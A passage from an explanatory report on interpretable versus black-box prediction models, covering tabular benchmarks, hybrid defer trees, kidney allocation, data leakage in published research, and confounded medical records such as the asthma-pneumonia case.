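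Someone also has to examine an interpretable model after it is fitted and improve its inputs, as the power engineers did in New York. Benchmarks rarely include this work, and the logistic regression here got none of it. On tables with more than 99 inputs, the researchers replaced the original inputs with mathematical combinations of them, so people could not have interpreted the fitted model. The comparison shows what a standard logistic regression achieves, and a credit analyst who spent a few weeks improving it might do better.

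If each of the 14 data sets were a fair coin toss between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost, the probability of TabPFN-3 winning at least 13 would be 15/16,384, or less than one in a thousand, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. To judge whether the lead was big enough to matter, Baesens and colleagues treated any difference in AUROC below 0.01 as practically equal. By that standard, they put the probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost at 57%, and the probability that the two are practically equal at 43%. The probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression was 87%. The 0.01 limit is a convention, and a lender with millions of customers might profit from a smaller gain.

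Finally, cross-validation tests models on loans from the same period and lender as the training data, so these figures don't show which model would perform best after a recession or at another bank. Leakage can also inflate every model's score, as it did in the heart-attack survey covered in the next section.

### Interpretable models in the large benchmarks

TabPFN and boosted trees are both black boxes, so a win for TabPFN doesn't directly show how either compares with interpretable models. Many large benchmarks have this limitation. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,030 data sets, far more than anyone before them, and ran boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN on them without tuning. No family of models won overall. Earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether trees or neural networks were better, and some had used only five or 11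 data sets.

Jiang and colleagues also dropped every data set on which none of four reference models scored between 0.1 and 0.9. That removes the easiest data sets, where a simple model would probably tie with a complex one. If interpretable models are later added to the collection, the average gap between them and complex models should therefore be larger than in an unfiltered sample.

TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets that Nick Erickson and colleagues published in 2025, is more useful here because it ranks an EBM and linear models alongside the black boxes. In its first results, the EBM ranked below tuned boosted trees and above the linear models. However, TabArena ranks methods by Elo ratings, which depend on how often a method wins, not by how much. An EBM that always lost by 0.002 would get the same rating as one that always lost by 0.05.

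Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared only interpretable methods. They tested nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real data sets in total. For quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently the most accurate. For yes-or-no outcomes, there was no stable ranking, and the researchers could not predict the best method from data set properties such as the number of cases or the balance between the two outcomes.

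Most of the high-stakes decisions in this report depend on yes-or-no outcomes, such as default or rearrest. For these, a team that finds one interpretable model less accurate than XGBoost has learned little about interpretable models in general. It should try several and choose among them by cross-validation on the training data, because choosing by test score would exaggerate the chosen model's accuracy. This takes time, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce sparse models took much longer to train.

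Their comparison did not include a black box, so their results cannot show how much less accurate the best interpretable model is. They cite a smaller study by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on GAMs, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### Small trees against XGBoost

Rudin's own group has published one of the more direct comparisons. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) gives results for both a carefully optimised sparse tree and XGBoost on 17 data sets. It also includes a hybrid that uses small trees for most cases and passes the rest, at most 25%, to XGBoost. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for six of the data sets and the average for all 17.

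| Data set | One sparse tree | Hybrid | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging (a US health poll) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Heloc (the FICO contest) | 70.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Adult (income) | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| California (housing) | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Wine | 83.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Rl | 76.1 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.9 |

A single tree was within one percentage point of XGBoost, or ahead of it, on six of the 17 data sets. It trailed by one to two points on five and by more than two on the other six, with a largest gap of 6.6 points. Rudin's claim fits the first six data sets well. They include FICO's data, where the gap of 0.6 points is smaller than the standard error of either result. Heile and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that a gap remains on data that are not noisy.

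These figures are for single trees, which are among the most restricted interpretable models, so an EBM might close some of the larger gaps. But the black box here is XGBoost, which did much worse than TabPFN-3 on the credit data.

### How a tree decides to defer

In the hybrid, each leaf of a tree either makes a prediction or defers, which means it passes its cases on. If all cases have equal weight, the training algorithm looks for the tree with the smallest value of

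τ × (number of leaves − 1) + number of errors + η × number of deferred cases.

The errors include those the black box makes on deferred cases. The constant τ (tau) is the penalty for each extra leaf, and η (eta) is the penalty for each deferred case.

Suppose 200 training cases reach a leaf. The best single prediction is wrong for 40 of them, the black box is wrong for 20, and η is 0.05. Deferring to the black box gives a loss of 20 + 0.05 × 200 = 30, which is less than 40, so the leaf defers. If the black box were wrong for 34 cases, the loss from deferring would be 44, and the leaf would use the best single prediction.

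Deferred cases go to a second small tree, which can also predict or defer, and so on. Only cases that every tree defers reach the black box. A tree may defer cases because the black box did well on them in training, when it did well only because it overfitted. Heile and colleagues therefore train each later stage on the whole data set, but give less weight to cases far from the deferred ones.

On average, the hybrid reduced the accuracy gap with XGBoost from 1.8 percentage points to 0.4. In a wider test on 25 data sets, it came within two points of XGBoost on all of them when it could defer about 40% of cases. Earlier hybrid methods had to defer most cases to get that close.

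The people whose cases reach the black box still get a decision that nobody can follow. If a court used such a system, up to a quarter of defendants might get such decisions, and they would tend to be the defendants whose risk is hardest to judge. The court could send these cases to a person instead, but then the accuracy figures above would no longer apply.

### Counting wrong decisions about kidneys

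*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to donated kidneys. In the United States, coordinators offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted, often because they deteriorated while coordinators looked for someone to accept them. Coordinators can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, but this bypasses patients higher on the list.

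The models predict the probability p that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. Pollack and colleagues set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence at 1, and for moving an easy one out of it at 0.5. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for keeping a kidney in sequence and 0.5 × p for moving it. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so a kidney should stay in sequence if p is at least 2/3.

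Their interpretable system, the Arbitrator, combines one decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each leaf or rule has a 99% confidence interval for the share of such kidneys that were accepted early, and it gives a recommendation only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. For example, one leaf covers kidneys with a very poor quality score, extensive scarring and damaged blood vessels. Its interval runs from 3% to 7%, so the leaf's recommendation is to move these kidneys out of sequence. If neither the tree nor the rules give a recommendation, or if they conflict, the Arbitrator defers. In the tests, XGBoost made the deferred decisions in place of a human expert.

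On 21,574 test kidneys, XGBoost was right 81.5% of the time, the Arbitrator 80.2% and a single decision tree 78.8%. A logistic regression scored 75.8%, but it used only five inputs, while the other models could use nearly 200. Its score is therefore weak evidence about logistic regression as a method.

The accuracy of the Arbitrator's rules varied greatly between groups of kidneys. The last column is calculated from the rounded accuracies.

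| Who could decide | Kidneys | XGBoost | Arbitrator | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rules agreed | 17,121 | 85.3% | 84.9% | about 70 |
| Only the tree | 1,689 | 65.8% | 56.5% | about 160 |
| Only the rules | 1,371 | 65.3% | 60.6% | about 60 |
| Neither, or they conflicted | 1,393 | 70.4% | deferred to XGBoost | 0 |

A gap of 1.3 percentage points therefore means about 290 more wrong decisions, or one for every 75 kidneys. XGBoost made about 3,990 wrong decisions. The Arbitrator kept a hard-to-place kidney in sequence in roughly 220 of the extra cases and moved one unnecessarily in the other 70. Of 2,738 discarded kidneys of reasonable quality, it flagged 1,920 for faster placement, 159 fewer than XGBoost. A flag would not guarantee a transplant, but some patients would probably have missed out on one because of this difference.

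Three quarters of the extra mistakes came from the 14% of kidneys where only one of the two interpretable models could decide. If the Arbitrator had deferred those kidneys too, it would have made only about 70 more mistakes than XGBoost, and rules would still have decided 79% of cases. For most kidneys, then, using interpretable models sacrificed almost no accuracy. A hospital could limit them to those kidneys, provided that it accepts a black box or finds enough experts for the remaining fifth.

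A recommendation is "wrong" here if it did not match what happened in the past, which depended on what surgeons were willing to accept. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the 113 leaves and rules behind the decisions with published research. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight would move kidneys out of sequence when the donor had signs of acute kidney injury, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys do not necessarily do worse after transplantation. The audit was exploratory, and doctors would have to check its conclusions. XGBoost learned from the same records and may have picked up the same pattern. If so, every decision that repeats it counts as correct in XGBoost's accuracy score.

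## How data leakage inflates accuracy unseen

The accuracy figures in the previous section are useful only if a model's score on test cases shows how well it will predict in practice. Data leakage inflates that score, often with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Why a test set misses the leak

Take an invented hospital that wants to predict, when patients arrive, who will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its old records list every drug that doctors prescribed during each stay. One antibiotic appears in the records of 80% of the patients who developed sepsis and 5% of the others. For a model with a single yes-or-no input, the AUROC is the average of the share of positive cases that have the input and the share of negative cases that lack it:

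(0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875.

New patients have not received any drugs when they arrive, so the model gives them all the same risk, and its real AUROC is 0.5.

A held-out test set would not reveal this leak, because the test patients come from the same old records and have the same antibiotic column. Overfitting usually shows up as lower accuracy on the test set than on the training set, but a leak like this one raises accuracy on both.

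Testing on later data can also miss leakage. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised an XGBoost model for predicting who would develop high blood pressure within a year. Its developers had tested it on data from the following year and reported an AUROC of 0.870, but five of its six most important inputs were common blood-pressure drugs. The model may have mostly found people who already had high blood pressure but whose records did not yet mention it. The developers had published the ranking in an appendix, while their article discussed lower-ranked inputs.

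Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did not have a corrected score for that model, but they measured a similar leak in data on COVID-19 patients. A model that predicted admission to intensive care had an AUROC of 0.76 when its inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after that admission. Without that input, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the share of predicted admissions that really happened fell from 49% to 17%.

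Opacity makes such leaks easier to miss. In a point score, the antibiotic would be one of a few lines on a card, and a doctor could object that nobody has prescribed it yet. A boosted-tree model may have hundreds of inputs, and its users normally see only the risk it calculates. *Medical Data Mining* (2009) describes how Rosset, Perlich and colleagues won two medical prediction contests in 2008, partly by finding leaks and using them on purpose. They thought the real danger lay in ordinary projects, where a model relies on a leak without its developers knowing.

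### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage broadly, as a false relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They distinguish eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | A team reports accuracy on the cases it used for training. |
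| Processing before the split | A team adds copies of rare cases and then splits the data, so the same case ends up in both sets. |
| Choosing inputs before the split | A team picks the 20 genes most closely related to a disease, using the test patients as well. |
| Duplicates | A patient's record appears twice, once in each set. |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model uses blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. |
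| Temporal leakage | A team trains a forecasting model on 2020 data and tests it on 2015 data. |
| Dependent cases | Both sets contain tissue images from the same patients, although the model is for new patients. |
| Biased choice of test cases | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. |

Earlier writers did not count a biased choice of test cases as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other leakage, it makes a model look better than it is.

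Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. The 2022 draft of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and the published version reduced this to 294. The latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's web page of the same name. Almost a quarter of these come from one review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

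Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, since most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The count can't be used to estimate what share of all machine-learning papers have leakage, because the list includes only fields where somebody found errors. Leakage also affects well-known work. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in the pair's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, mentions a cancer paper that *Nature* published in 2020. Other researchers had cited it more than 600 times before anyone found the leak.

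The list also includes the 2019 review of clinical models from the previous section. According to Princeton University, 48 of the 71 studies it covered chose inputs using the training and test data together. In that review, machine learning beat logistic regression only in the comparisons at high risk of bias, so leakage may have produced some of machine learning's apparent advantage.

### Civil wars and the advantage that disappeared

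Research on predicting civil wars provides more direct evidence that leaks can favour complex models. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, but several papers then reported that random forests and AdaBoost, a boosting method, did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a literature search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used a test set and shared all their code and data. They found errors only in the four papers that claimed complex models were better, all of which had appeared in leading journals.

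One of these papers used inputs that were stand-ins for civil war itself. Another filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and the remaining two incorrectly reused a data set with missing values already filled in. Filling in missing values can cause a leak because software estimates each one from the rest of the table. If the table includes the outcome, the software may assign every country at war a typical wartime income, and a model can then predict the war from the income.

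Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and ran the models again. In three cases, the complex models were no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Researchers had designed the logistic regressions to explain past wars, so they had not tuned them for prediction.

The corrected comparisons do not prove that the models are equally good. Civil wars are rare, and one of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its reported AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. If the corrected comparisons also involve few wars, they could miss a moderate advantage for the complex models. But the large advantages the four papers reported came from data leakage.

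Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the complex models gained more from leakage because they pick up false patterns more easily. One of the 2008 contests that Rosset and colleagues won shows how this can happen. Contestants had to identify the hospital records of patients who caught pneumonia during their stay. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records, so a patient with no other illness was left with a record that listed no conditions, which was a strong sign of pneumonia.

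A logistic regression that treated the number of listed conditions as a quantity had an AUROC of 0.80. It could only raise or lower the risk steadily with each condition, so it could not single out zero. When Rosset and colleagues let it treat each number as a separate category, the AUROC rose to 0.88. Trees can single out zero without this change, so a comparison between the first regression and a random forest could have favoured the forest because it was better at exploiting the organisers' mistake.

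### Heart attacks in a survey of 442,067 people

If the leak is a plain yes-or-no input, every kind of model can use it. The September 2026 study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, discussed earlier for its test of LIME and SHAP, measured the effect on ten models. Their data came from a 2022 US telephone survey of 442,067 people, 5.7% of whom said a doctor had diagnosed them with a heart attack. Many earlier studies had used this survey to predict heart disease, with AUROCs close to 0.89.

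Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspected leakage from two of the 39 inputs that earlier studies had used. One was a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and the other was a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack. Before training any models, the researchers decided which inputs to remove. They then trained each model on five random splits of the data. The table gives the average AUROCs.

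| Model | All 39 inputs | Without angina and chest scan | Also without stroke | 15 self-reported inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8326 | 0.8192 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.8912 | 0.8407 | 0.8331 | 0.8208 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8354 | 0.8225 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8332 | 0.8178 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8353 | 0.8223 |
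| LightGBM | 0.8925 | 0.8428 | 0.8349 | 0.8211 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8362 | 0.8224 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8352 | 0.8218 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8309 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8359 | 0.8222 |

Removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051. This is about an eighth of the models' advantage over chance, so most of their ability to rank people did not depend on the suspected leak. The loss was greater among the people the models rated most at risk. The EBM's average precision fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged people who had had a heart attack, averaged over different cutoffs.

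The ten models' scores spanned a range of 0.0028 with all 39 inputs and 0.0045 without the two inputs, so removing them widened the range slightly, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe the result as a collapse into a narrow band. The leak inflated every score but, unlike the leaks in the civil-war papers, did not make complex models look better than simple ones. The fact that ten different models all scored 0.89 is therefore no evidence that the score is sound.

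The researchers had decided in advance to call the EBM non-inferior to another model if the data ruled out its being worse by more than 0.005. The EBM met this standard against all nine other models, with every set of inputs. Without the two suspect inputs, it trailed the best model, TabICL, by 0.001, or about one pair in 1,000. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

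This strongly supports Rudin's view on one large data set. However, the foundation models were older than the ones that did best on the credit data, and TabPFNv2 was given samples of only 10,000 people at a time. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that newer models may do better.

Removing any useful input lowers accuracy, so a fall in accuracy alone does not prove that the input was a leak. Removing past stroke lowered accuracy by about a further 0.008, although a stroke can be a legitimate warning sign of heart disease. Whether angina was a leak depends on timing. It would have been a fair input if a doctor diagnosed it years before the heart attack, but a survey that collects all its answers at once cannot show which came first. Some leakage may also remain, because the inputs still included the time since the last check-up, and people who have had a heart attack tend to see doctors more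 often.

A more basic problem is that anyone who can answer the survey can also say whether they have had a heart attack. A screening model would have to find undiagnosed or future cases, and the survey records neither. When the researchers applied the models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, accuracy fell by less than 0.002, but that survey has the same limitation.

The average scores also hid a difference between the sexes that was unrelated to the two removed inputs. At a cutoff chosen to detect about 85% of past heart attacks, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's and 75.4% of women's. XGBoost had nearly the same gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the EBM's gap to about one percentage point by removing its terms for sex and adjusting each group's starting score. Using a separate cutoff for each sex worked about as well for both models, so the correction did not require an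 interpretable model.

### Records that doctors complete too late

Hospital records are especially prone to leakage because staff keep adding to them. Hospitals use standard diagnosis codes for billing and finalise them only after the patient has left or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict deaths in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. They trained the models on earlier admissions and tested them on later admissions of patients who were not in the training data.

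Despite this careful split, the AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. These scores were higher than those of published models that used the same data and many more inputs. The odds ratios from the logistic regression show where the accuracy came from. A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, which would raise a patient's risk from 2% to 82%. Palliative care multiplied the odds by 98 and brain death by 113, but hospitals don't need a model to predict that a brain-dead patient will die.

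Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 frequently cited studies based on this database or an earlier version of it. Of the 92 that predicted something during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from the same stay, although the database's documentation warns against this. The review does not show how much the codes raised each study's score. Some codes are harmless, because doctors usually know on admission that a patient has diabetes. Others are unsafe even when marked "present on admission", because hospitals add these marks afterwards as well.

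*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that training data for sepsis alerts may include treatment that doctors have already begun, such as antibiotics for suspected sepsis. Checking the dates may not reveal this leak, because the prescription can come before the official diagnosis. A model that relies on such prescriptions can have a high AUROC and still be of little use, because it only raises the alarm once a doctor already suspects sepsis.

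The same article describes a leak caused by where researchers cut off patients' records. They may use a sepsis patient's record from admission until sepsis begins, and everyone else's record until discharge. Events that usually happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, will then appear mostly in the records of patients without sepsis. The model can learn to treat these events as signs of low risk, although they show only that the record runs to the end of the stay.

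### The patient number that predicted cancer

In the other 2008 contest, the KDD Cup, the leak was in the patient's identification number. Contestants had to find breast cancer in data from X-ray images of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, plotted the cases against the patient numbers and found separate groups:

| Patient number | Patients | With cancer |
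|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 18 of the 21 |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | none |

The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. Models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the patient number, but listed about 1,100 before a mistake when they had it.

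Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem. Each suspicious spot in an image came with 117 measurements, which the organisers did not explain. Using only non-cancerous spots, Perlich and colleagues tried to predict from these measurements which group of patients each spot came from. The AUROC was 0.865 for the group with the lowest patient numbers and 0.75 for the group with the highest. The images probably differed slightly between sources, for example because the machines were set up differently. Any reasonable model could therefore partly infer the source and, with it, the chance of cancer, so Perlich and colleagues concluded that every team's score was probably too high.

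Interpretable models help people find leaks only if the inputs have a clear meaning. The winning models were linear, and linear models are normally easy to read, but a reader can't judge whether a weight on "measurement 64" makes sense without knowing what it measures.

### Embryos that are too easy to reject

Some leaks arise from the choice of test cases rather than through an input. The embryo-selection model mentioned earlier had a reported AUROC that was too high because its test included many obvious cases. Published scores for such models vary widely. *Time-lapse technology for embryo culture and selection* cites a model with an AUROC of 0.93, from a study of 8,836 embryos that was not limited to those chosen for transfer. Lassen, Kragh and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection*, tested their model only on transferred embryos with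 a known outcome. Its AUROC was between 0.621 and 0.707, depending on the embryo's age.

Easy cases could explain a difference of this size. By the same calculation as in the earlier example, a model with an AUROC of 0.65 on plausible embryos would score 0.93 overall if 80% of the failing embryos in the test were so poor that the model always ranked them last.

The two studies used different models and data, so we cannot tell how much of the gap has this cause. Testing only on transferred embryos may also be too strict, since embryologists have already rejected the weaker ones. Trials on patients avoid the problem, and *Application of a methodological framework for the development and multicenter validation* says that recent randomised trials suggest AI selection does no better than careful assessment by embryologists.

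### What a readable model would show

Choosing an interpretable model does not prevent data leakage, which inflates its score as much as a black box's. In the heart-attack survey, removing the two suspect inputs lowered the EBM's score by 0.0497 and XGBoost's by 0.0500. With the hospital billing codes, the logistic regression had the highest of the three inflated scores.

Interpretable models make some leaks easier to see. *Label leakage unmasked* criticises autism screening models whose inputs include the answers to a short questionnaire, even though the labels come from the same answers. A neural network with near-perfect accuracy on this data might look like a breakthrough. An interpretable point score would consist almost entirely of the questionnaire's items, and anyone who knew the questionnaire would recognise them.

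However, people can also find such leaks in a black box if they have access to it. The blood-pressure drugs were found by ranking an XGBoost model's inputs. Ramadan and colleagues ranked the inputs of their random forest and XGBoost models and found palliative care and "do not resuscitate" orders near the top of both lists. A leak that raises accuracy a lot will usually rank high, so even a rough explanation method may find it. Leaks spread thinly over many inputs are harder to find this way. A readable model has the greatest advantage over a secret one, since outsiders may not even know which inputs the secret model has.

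Most of the eight types of leakage would be hard to see in any model. A reader can't tell from a formula whether the test set contained duplicates or whether researchers used test cases to choose the inputs. Of the four civil-war papers, only the one that used proxies for war had inputs a reader could have objected to. The other three used ordinary inputs but filled in missing values incorrectly. Kapoor and Narayanan found all four errors by going through the code, and they say nobody could have caught any of them by reading the papers.

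They therefore want researchers to answer 21 questions about possible leaks when they publish a model, including why each input is legitimate. Ramadan and colleagues recommend briefly stating when each type of input becomes available. Both proposals work equally well for black boxes and interpretable models, but someone still has to notice a bad answer.

Rosset and colleagues recommend giving a model only information that existed when it would have had to make its prediction. This can be difficult even for a careful team. When they helped IBM predict which companies would buy its products, they wanted to use text from the companies' websites. They had no copies of the sites from before the purchases, and some current sites mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product the companies had already bought. The team deleted the product names it could think of, but could not rule out subtler traces of a purchase.

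## How errors and confounders in the data go unnoticed

A model can be dangerous even if its data contains no leaks. Medical records reflect the treatment patients received as well as how ill they were. A label may measure something other than what the model is meant to predict, and a zero may mean that nobody took a measurement. The test cases usually have the same faults as the training cases, so a model can learn the faults and still score well.

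### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States developed models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

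The project had also tried a method that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept their risk low.

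Suppose 25% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home, 8% die in intensive care, and 11% of other patients die under their usual care. The records show only the 8% and the 11%, so a model rates asthmatics as lower risk. If the hospital then sends them home, their risk rises to 25%. A held-out test set would not reveal the problem, because about 8% of its asthmatics died too.

Caruana and colleagues are sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The project's researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input, but they worried about similar patterns they could not see. For example, if pregnant women also got prompt and aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change its weight for asthma.

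The rule learner revealed the problem with asthma without anyone having to read the neural network. After that, anyone could have tested the network by switching the asthma input on and off for the same patient. Readable models are most useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for, and a team can train one just to check its data.

### What a GAM found in the same records

Caruana and colleagues reused one of the project's data sets, which had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

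| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GAM with 10 terms for pairs of inputs | 0.858 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The GAM with pair terms is an early form of the EBM. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the GAM and the neural networks were probably about equally accurate.

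The GAM also predicted a lower risk for asthmatics. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) measured the three effects on the same 1980s records. A history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient with an average risk of 10.9%, asthma would lower the estimate to 8.9%. The original team had missed the chest pain effect, the largest of the three, even though it had a readable model and was looking for problems.

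### Editing a curve

A GAM's score is a sum of separate curves, so its builders can edit one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They centre each curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

Deleting the asthma column from the data and retraining the model would be less reliable than editing the model's asthma term directly. An edit leaves every other curve unchanged, but with retraining, related inputs such as wheezing could take over part of asthma's effect.

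The editor still has to choose a value for the asthma term, and the data do not supply one. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as harmless, although Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics who stay out of hospital have a much higher risk. A positive value has to come from doctors' judgement, and the right value also depends on why asthmatics survived. The North Carolina Medical Journal gives a slightly different explanation, that people with asthma sought care as soon as they noticed symptoms and then received high-quality care. If arriving early was part of the reason, which the curve cannot show, some of the lower risk was already present when they reached hospital, and a large upward correction would be wrong.

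Builders cannot use the old records to check whether removing the asthma pattern was right. The pattern holds in those records, so the edited model will probably look slightly worse on them.

### Whether the prediction was wrong

Alex London, the philosopher who defends well-tested black boxes, argues that the asthma prediction was correct because, under standard care, asthmatics were less likely to die than some other patients. A hospital could use such a model to find groups that need more care than they usually get. The model becomes dangerous only when someone mistakes its output for the risk without treatment. London adds that this applies to all patients, not only asthmatics, because everyone's recorded outcome depends on the care they received. He again recommends using a model only for the exact task on which developers have tested it.

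London is right that the fault lay in the intended use. But the project was building its models for that use, and the neural networks were strong candidates for a clinical trial. The researchers recognised the mismatch because they read a rule that made no medical sense. The clinical trials he asks for might have revealed the harm, but only after hospitals had sent asthmatics home. If asthmatics were a small share of the patients, the average result might even have looked good.

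London also says that even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous if it had full information about treatments. That would require records of enough asthmatics who did not get intensive care, and there may have been few of them.

However, his point about everyone's outcomes raises a serious problem for model editing. Suppose a heart condition raises the risk of death from 11% to 25% without treatment, and treatment lowers it to 14%. The model's curve would rise from 11% to 14%. Doctors expect a rise, so nobody would object, even though the curve would hide most of the danger. Readers can notice a treatment effect that reverses a curve, but they are likely to miss one that only flattens it. Even after someone corrects the asthma term, the model does not estimate how patients would do at home.

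### Zeros and averages in place of measurements

The curve for heart rate revealed another fault in the pneumonia records. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a rate in the normal range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero, or had not measured them. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), including Rudin and Caruana, examined how this affected an EBM.

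The EBM gave patients with a "zero" heart rate −0.04 points on the log-odds scale. It had no data between 38 and 125 beats per minute, so it interpolated from the abnormal rates on either side and gave +0.22 points. If a hospital entered a healthy patient's real rate of 80, the model would predict odds of death about 1.3 times as high as if it had entered zero. Tests on the old records could not detect this error because no patient in them had a recorded rate in that range. Chen and colleagues corrected the model by lowering that stretch of the curve to about the level at zero. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem.

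Many data scientists fill in missing values with the average of the recorded ones. Chen and colleagues found this in intensive care data on the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. A low ratio is dangerous, and a ratio near 1,000 is healthy. Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient's oxygen is obviously fine, so 60% of patients had no value and were assigned the average, 323.6. The EBM's curve had a deep, narrow dip in risk at this number, with high risk just below and just above it.

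In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 600 healthy patients have a missing ratio filled in as about 323, and their risk of death is 5%. Another ten have a measured ratio of about 323 and a 20% risk. Because all 610 have the same value and about 32 of them die, the model gives each a risk of about 5%. Its overall accuracy barely drops because it is wrong about only ten people, but those ten are seriously ill. Editing the curve can't fix this, since no single risk estimate is right for both groups. The builder has to give missing measurements their own code, such as −1, and retrain the model.

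Chen and colleagues also automated the search. Their program finds the part of each curve that contains the input's average and checks whether the curve bends unusually sharply there. It flagged four of 13 numerical inputs, including heart rate, where the spike was so small that the researchers had missed it by eye.

More advanced methods of filling in missing values did not solve the problem. Two of them estimated each missing P/F ratio from the patient's other data. The true values were probably near 1,000, but both methods gave much lower estimates, which made low ratios look safer than they are. This affected patients with ratios anywhere from 0 to 800 and left no obvious dip at a single value.

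### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. Suppose the risk of death rises smoothly with the level of some substance in the blood and reaches 20% at 5. If doctors start treatment at 5 and it halves the risk, patients just below 5 have a 20% risk and patients just above it have a 10% risk. An EBM builds its curves from small steps, so it can show this sudden drop, whereas a smooth curve would blur it.

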